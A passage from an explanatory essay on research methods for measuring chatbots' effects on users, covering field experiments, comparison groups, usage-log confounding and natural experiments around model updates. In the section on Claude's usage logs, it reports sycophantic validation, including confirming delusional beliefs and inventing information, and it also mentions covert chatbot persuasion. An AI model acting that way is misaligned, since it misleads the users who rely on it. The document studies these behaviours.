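The chatbots may still have had an effect, though probably not a large one. Combining the published estimates from the experiment's two waves gives a change in average toxicity of 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.14. The share of people who had another comment removed was 0.8 percentage points lower with a chatbot, plus or minus about 6.5, so the chatbots could have prevented further removals for one person in twenty.

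The chatbots would have looked more promising from the transcripts alone. In the second wave, 34% of conversations included some self-reflection, and a few people promised to do better. But people who reflected did not change their behavior more than others. They may have said what they thought the chatbot wanted to hear, or found their good intentions hard to keep. Foote and colleagues also found that people with a more toxic history had more hostile conversations, so the chatbots may have mainly reached people who had little to change.

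By contrast, the paid survey experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* had large effects on petition signing. The studies differed in more than payment. Survey participants could sign a petition in a moment, right after the conversation, while Reddit users had to break a habit over several weeks to post less abuse. The Reddit conversations were also short, with a median of three messages from each side.

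Velez and colleagues compare field and survey effects more cleanly because they measured both on users of the same platform. They built a chatbot service and let 3,160 people use it for four weeks before the covert persuasion began. That persuasion had far less effect than one open conversation, largely because the topic seldom came up. On Reddit, the conversations took place but behavior did not measurably change. Effects measured in paid surveys can therefore shrink in ordinary life for at least two reasons. People may never have the conversation, or they may have it and not act on it.

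### Compared with what?

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that chatbots' effect on society depends on what people would have done without them. The studies he describes show how much this comparison matters.

| Outcome | Alternative to the chatbot | Result with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness after 15 minutes | Watching YouTube or sitting with one's thoughts | Larger fall in loneliness |
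| Loneliness after 15 minutes | Chatting online with a stranger | About the same |
| Beliefs about crime and vaccines | No research | More accurate |
| Beliefs about crime and vaccines | Searching the internet | About the same |
| Political persuasion | No persuasive message | Large effect |
| Political persuasion | Written message | Smaller advantage |
| Political persuasion | Video ad | Mixed results |

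The table also helps explain why chatting with a model reduced loneliness in one experiment while giving up AI reduced it in another. Using a chatbot can reduce loneliness more than watching YouTube does, but less than spending time with the people the chatbot replaces.

Tappin criticizes a trial of another therapy chatbot, Therabot, because its control group was on a waiting list. Having to wait for available help may make people feel worse, which would exaggerate the chatbot's benefit. The same could apply to Mindsurf if the control group knew it would get the app later. But some people's real alternative to an AI therapist is a long wait, so a waiting-list control isn't always wrong.

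The choice of comparison also affects how the law applies. The EU's ban on manipulation covers decisions that people would not otherwise have made, but Tappin points out that neither the AI Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means. The comparison could be with no AI, a different version of the same AI, or the information a person would have found elsewhere.

A figure on behavior can be misleading without a comparison. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of participants who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice. Some of them would presumably have done the same thing without the advice, so the 75% does not measure the size of the model's influence.

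In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), about 420 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after talking with a chatbot, talking with another participant, or getting no advice. The average donation was £25.80 with the chatbot, £28.30 with another participant and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not significant. Compared with no advice, the chatbot could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1.

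Participants found the chatbot much more convincing than the human advisers, and it wrote eight times as many words and shared more facts, but there was no detectable difference in donations. A model raised donations in the earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, but that model was instructed to raise them, while this one only had to give advice.

A comparison can also make it look as if the model changed people when the alternative did. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes of conversation, 70% of those who talked with the AI chose AI for the future, compared with 46% of those who talked with a person. About two thirds of participants had chosen AI at the start, so most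 of the gap arose because talking with a person made people more willing to talk with a person again.

### Who takes part?

The same experiments show that a model's effect can depend on whether people wanted to use it. Participants rated the AI's support clearly above a stranger's only if they had chosen the AI beforehand. The AI was equally empathetic whether or not they had chosen it, according to another model's ratings. A study of volunteers who like talking to chatbots could therefore overstate how much other people would benefit from them.

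Paying people to stop using AI selects participants differently. Zhao and colleagues included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those who depend on it most. Those people might gain the most contact with others by stopping, or might struggle most without it. Researchers could learn more by randomizing the sum offered and comparing the effects of stopping on people who accept a low offer with the effects on those who accept only a high one.

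*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations. The Reddit experiment partly avoids this problem because it measured outcomes using public comments and moderation records rather than surveys, although participants knew they were in a study.

How well these findings apply to newer models is uncertain. The Reddit chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their failure is weak evidence about what current models could do. Substitution may depend less on how persuasive a model is than on how often people use it, and substitution could increase as models take over more tasks.

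Zhao and colleagues expect studies of new users to become harder as non-users become rarer, which makes experiments that pay people to stop using AI more important. But these experiments change AI use for only a few people at a time. Tappin points out that if nearly everyone uses AI, the friend someone would have called may be busy with a chatbot. Someone who gives up AI for two weeks may then find fewer people to talk to than if everyone had stopped together.

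## What can usage logs show without an experiment?

A company's usage logs cover everyone who uses its service, while field experiments reach a limited number of people. Logs can show what people ask a model, what it answers and how often they come back. They are much weaker evidence of the model's effects, because the company doesn't randomize anything and users decide for themselves how much to use the model and what for.

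Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's users are lonely, and that 60% of the lonely users and 20% of the others use it heavily. Suppose also that the chatbot has no effect on distress, and that 30% of the lonely users and 10% of the others are distressed however much they use it.

| Out of 1,000 users | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 120 | 80 |
| Not lonely | 160 | 640 |
| Distressed | 52 | 88 |
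| Share distressed | 18.6% | 12.2% |

Heavy users are about one and a half times as likely to be distressed as light users, but only because more of them are lonely. This is an example of selection, where people who choose heavy use already differ from those who don't. Selection can make a helpful chatbot look harmful. If heavy use lowered distress among lonely people from 30% to 24%, heavy users would still be distressed more often than light users (16% versus 12.2%).

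A company that had asked people about loneliness before they started using the chatbot could compare heavy and light users within each group.

Reverse causation, where the outcome affects use, is a related problem. Someone who loses her job may talk to the chatbot every night that week. The order of events in the logs doesn't establish whether the job loss or the heavy use came first, since she may not mention the job until the third night.

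### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied the emotional use of ChatGPT through logs and a randomized trial. For the log analysis, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used a language model to label over 3 million conversations for signs such as affection or a search for support. They also surveyed 4,076 users. Even among some 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most almost never showed any given sign, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users could therefore hide a large effect on a small group.

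In a separate sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotion were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. A human-sounding voice might bring out people's feelings, or people who want an emotional conversation might choose to speak.

The trial helps to separate these explanations because the researchers decided who would use voice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and were told to spend at least five minutes a day on it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

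Voice users in the trial did not clearly show more emotion than text users, so Phang and colleagues conclude that people seeking emotional conversations choose voice. That choice probably explains much of the difference between voice and text users in the logs, but the trial was also unusual because nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode and many had to discuss topics they hadn't chosen.

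The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition.

This second result comes from a randomized trial, but it isn't a randomized comparison, because participants decided how long to spend beyond the five-minute instruction. Their average use ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day. The correlation between time spent and the change in contact with other people was −0.22, so differences in time accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change.

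Events during the trial are a more plausible confounder of this correlation than differences at the start. A participant who broke up with her partner in the second week might then see fewer people and use the chatbot more. Differences at the start don't easily explain the correlation, because people who began with less social contact used the chatbot slightly more but also tended to gain contact over the four weeks. Phang and colleagues suggest that this gain may be regression to the mean, in which people with unusually low scores tend to score closer to average the next time.

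| Comparison | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the logs | A small group accounts for much of the emotional use | Users chose how, and how much, to use ChatGPT |
| Assigned voices and topics | Neither had a detectable effect on people who finished | 1,558 of 2,539 recruits didn't finish |
| Heavy and light users in the trial | Heavy use can identify people worth studying | Nobody randomized the amount of use |

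The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people more or less lonely. It could also have missed small effects. With about 327 people per mode, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, or a difference perhaps half that size after adjusting for people's starting levels. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by only 0.10. To test whether heavy use itself does harm, researchers could randomly assign daily time limits.

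### Why adjusting for time can mislead

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported that people assigned to either voice mode were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned to text. That analysis adjusted for daily use, which the assigned mode had affected. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice.

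Comparing people who spent the same amount of time partly undoes the randomization. Six minutes a day was typical with the engaging voice but well above average with text, so the text users in this comparison are unusually fond of chatting. If such people tend to become lonelier for other reasons, text will look worse than voice even if neither has any effect. This bias could produce the pattern in the earlier version, though it may not be the only reason the results differ.

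A company analyzing its logs could make the same mistake by comparing two models "at equal usage". If one model makes people chat longer, that extra time is part of its effect, and the comparison leaves it out.

### Measuring what the model does

Logs are better suited to measuring how often a model behaves in ways that could harm users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The study measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will give the user false beliefs, replace her moral judgments or lead her to act against her own values.

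About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. A conversation counts as severe if, for example, the model confirms a delusional belief, even if the user becomes no more convinced, so the figure doesn't measure the model's influence on users.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for her. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The search also covered moderate cases, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that had an effect.

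The researchers consider these figures likely lower bounds, since many people who regret taking Claude's advice never return to say so, and usage logs don't record behavior outside the service. But false positives could make the figures too high. If the classifiers wrongly found distorted beliefs in one of every 5,000 conversations, those errors would account for 0.02 of the 0.048 percentage points. Some users might also have acted on the same belief without Claude.

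In the published check on the severity ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating. But the scale has only four levels, and a conversation that the model rated severe and a person rated moderate would count as agreement, so the check doesn't show how accurate the severe rate is. Privacy rules make further checks harder, because the researchers worked mainly from automated summaries of groups of conversations and could analyze each conversation only on its own. This also meant they couldn't follow a user's beliefs from week to week.

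### Users shape what the model does

In conversations that could distort users' beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which Claude emphatically agreed with what the user already believed. Users often sought this agreement and built on it, and in most groups of conversations the problem grew worse as the exchange went on. Invented information was a less common mechanism.

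This makes it hard to separate the model's influence from the user's. Someone who is already sure that her colleagues are following her may keep asking for confirmation until she gets it. The logs would show a strong link between validation and conviction, even if conviction came first. Emotional attachment creates a similar difficulty. Sharma and colleagues found more signs of actual harm in conversations where users seemed attached to Claude. But people who describe their attachment may also reveal more about their lives, which gives the classifiers more to detect.

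The mix of conversations can also change. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% in software development. Suppose the rate is 8% for relationship conversations and 1% for everything else. If relationship conversations grew from 5% to 10% of the total, the overall rate would rise from 1.35% to 1.7% without any change in the model.

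The rate of moderate or severe potential in user feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to those models, partly because different people may have started sending feedback.

### When a model suddenly changes

A sudden update can serve as a natural experiment, which is an event that changes the treatment for reasons unrelated to individual users. Although people choose how much to use a chatbot, its developer sets the date when its personality changes. If users' behavior shifts sharply that day, a gradual trend in who uses the chatbot is an unlikely explanation.

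*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of two chatbot updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than the model it replaced. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Many users said their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else.

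The updates very probably caused the reaction, and the language of loss is good evidence that some users were attached to the chatbot, not just to its usefulness. But the share of negative posts can rise without more users becoming unhappy. Suppose 13 of every 100 posts were negative before an update. If the few upset users who wrote them then posted about four times as often, they would write 53 negative posts. With the other 87 posts unchanged, the negative share would rise to 38%.

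De Freitas also points out that Reddit users aren't typical, and that people with fewer offline friends may react more strongly. The study doesn't show how the chatbot had affected people before the update, because someone can grieve for a companion that had made her life better.

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to changes and shutdowns across many services. They compiled 30 events on 19 platforms and used Reddit data to estimate how forum users' language changed afterward. Their model uses earlier posts and trends in other forums to predict what users would have written without the disruption, and they compared this prediction with the actual posts. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several of the increases were larger when the change removed features that had supported the relationship.

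These results probably overstate the effect of a typical update. Except for shutdowns and complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included only events with a documented negative reaction from users. That is a reasonable way to study disruptions, but it leaves out updates that users didn't mind.

A company could use its logs to follow the same users before and after an update, which would avoid counting the most vocal people several times. It would still need to track who leaves, because if the unhappiest users quit, the remaining conversations may look more cheerful.

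### Comparing changes in two groups

Something else may happen on the day of an update, such as a holiday or a news story. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a comparison group. For example, if the online store gives its French customers the new assistant in March and leaves its German customers with the old one, the German customers are the comparison group.

| Buyers per 100 users | February | March | Change |
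|---|---|---|---|
| France (new assistant from March) | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Germany (old assistant) | 7 | 9 | 2 |

The estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points. This assumes that French purchases would also have risen by 2 points without the new assistant. The store can check whether purchases in the two countries rose and fell together in earlier months, but a French television program about magnesium in March would still bias the estimate.

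The assumption is harder to defend when people choose to start using a chatbot. Outside researchers often face this problem because they rarely see companies' logs and have to rely on public posts. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika". It compared their posts in the year before and after they joined a Replika forum with the posts of similar users who discussed other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI. Language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased among the Replika users relative to the comparison groups.

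Matching people on their earlier posts removes some selection but not the effect of a new event. A divorce could lead someone to start using Replika and also to write about loneliness, and nothing in their posts from the previous year would reveal it. It is also uncertain when people started using Replika, because the study used the date of their first post in a Replika forum, and they may have started months earlier. Joining the forum may itself encourage people to discuss loneliness openly, even if they feel no lonelier than before.

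Yuan and colleagues say that randomizing companion chatbot use is neither practical nor ethical. That seems too strong, since Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long experiment that randomized how friendly a model was, and Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop using AI. The objection is stronger against assigning a companion chatbot to someone in crisis.

### Checking the methods against an experiment

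The best way to judge these methods is to apply them where a large experiment has already provided the answer. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this at the music service Pandora, which randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different numbers of ads for 21 months. The paper then analyzed 18 million listeners in the control group as if there had been no experiment, using the ordinary variation in how many ads they heard.

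| Estimated effect of one more ad per hour | Hours listened | Days active |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| Adjusting for past behavior, age and zip code | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Using local demand for ads as an instrument | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Following the same listeners over time | −6.6% | −2.4% |

The last row covers only people who were already listening before the experiment. For them, the experimental effects were −2.3% and −2.1%, so following the same people over time gave an estimate that was close to the experimental effect for active days but almost three times as large for hours.

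Adding background data made the estimates worse, which the researchers could not have known without the experiment. Adjusting for such data can remove harmless variation in ads along with the misleading kind, and the remaining variation may be less trustworthy.

The instrument was the average number of ads for each age group in each region, which depended on whom advertisers wanted to reach. It strongly predicted how many ads people heard, so it passed the standard test of an instrument's strength. But that test doesn't show whether the instrument affects the outcome in other ways, and these groups probably also had different listening habits. A better instrument for a chatbot company might be an outage that affected only users on certain servers, if the company had assigned users to servers without regard to their behavior.

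Reverse causation probably explains part of the error in the estimate for hours listened. Many advertisers limited how often one person could hear their ad, so people who listened all day sometimes ran out of ads. Long listening therefore lowered ads per hour, which made ads appear to reduce listening more than they did. A chatbot service could have the same problem if it switched heavy users to a smaller, less friendly model after a certain number of messages. In its logs, friendliness might then appear to reduce use.

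The observational analysis even got the direction of the effect on paid subscriptions wrong. It suggested that more ads led to fewer subscriptions, but in the experiment each extra ad per hour increased the share of subscribers by about 0.14 percentage points. The wrong result was also easy to explain, since people who dislike the free service might not want to pay for more of it.

In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023), matching and regression overestimated the effects of ads in 15 Facebook experiments. In half of the experiments, every method was off by a factor of three. The errors could be smaller or larger for chatbots, but the Facebook comparisons used much richer data than outside researchers can get from public posts.

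### Adding a small experiment to the logs

A company can use both large logs and a small experiment. Suppose a million of the online store's customers can choose a friendly or a neutral assistant, and those who choose the friendly one buy magnesium 5 percentage points more often. The store then randomly assigns 2,000 other customers to one of the two assistants and finds a difference of 1 point, plus or minus 2.6.

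The experiment is imprecise, but its range of −1.6 to 3.6 points excludes the 5-point difference in the logs. That difference is therefore too large by an estimated 4 points, plus or minus 2.6. Averaging the two results according to their precision would be a mistake, because the logs cover so many people that they would get over 99% of the weight, and the average would still be almost 5 points.

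The store could use the estimated error to correct other results. If the logs show a 6-point difference for vitamin D, subtracting 4 gives an estimate of 2 points. This assumes selection is equally strong for both products, which the store could check with another small experiment on vitamin D.

Logs can also make an experiment more precise. If customers' earlier purchases explain 30% of the variation in their later ones, adjusting for them gives an experiment with 2,000 customers about the same statistical power as one with 2,900 without the adjustment.

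A biased estimate from logs can still be useful for a decision that depends only on whether a change helps or harms. At the industry workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues, participants from two organizations said that predictions of long-term effects based on such data usually led to the same launch decisions as the actual long-term results. But they also noted that the margins of error tend to be too narrow because they don't account for possible confounding. An evaluator dividing influence between pathways needs to know the size of each effect as well as its direction.

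For measuring pathways, logs are most useful for showing how often something happens. Suppose an experiment finds that an alarming remark about heart rhythm raises magnesium purchases by 5 percentage points among people who hear it, and logs show that the assistant makes this remark in 2% of conversations. The remark would then add about 0.1 percentage points to purchases overall. This assumes that people who hear it in ordinary use respond like those in the experiment. They may not, because the assistant probably brings up heart rhythm most often with users already worried about their hearts.
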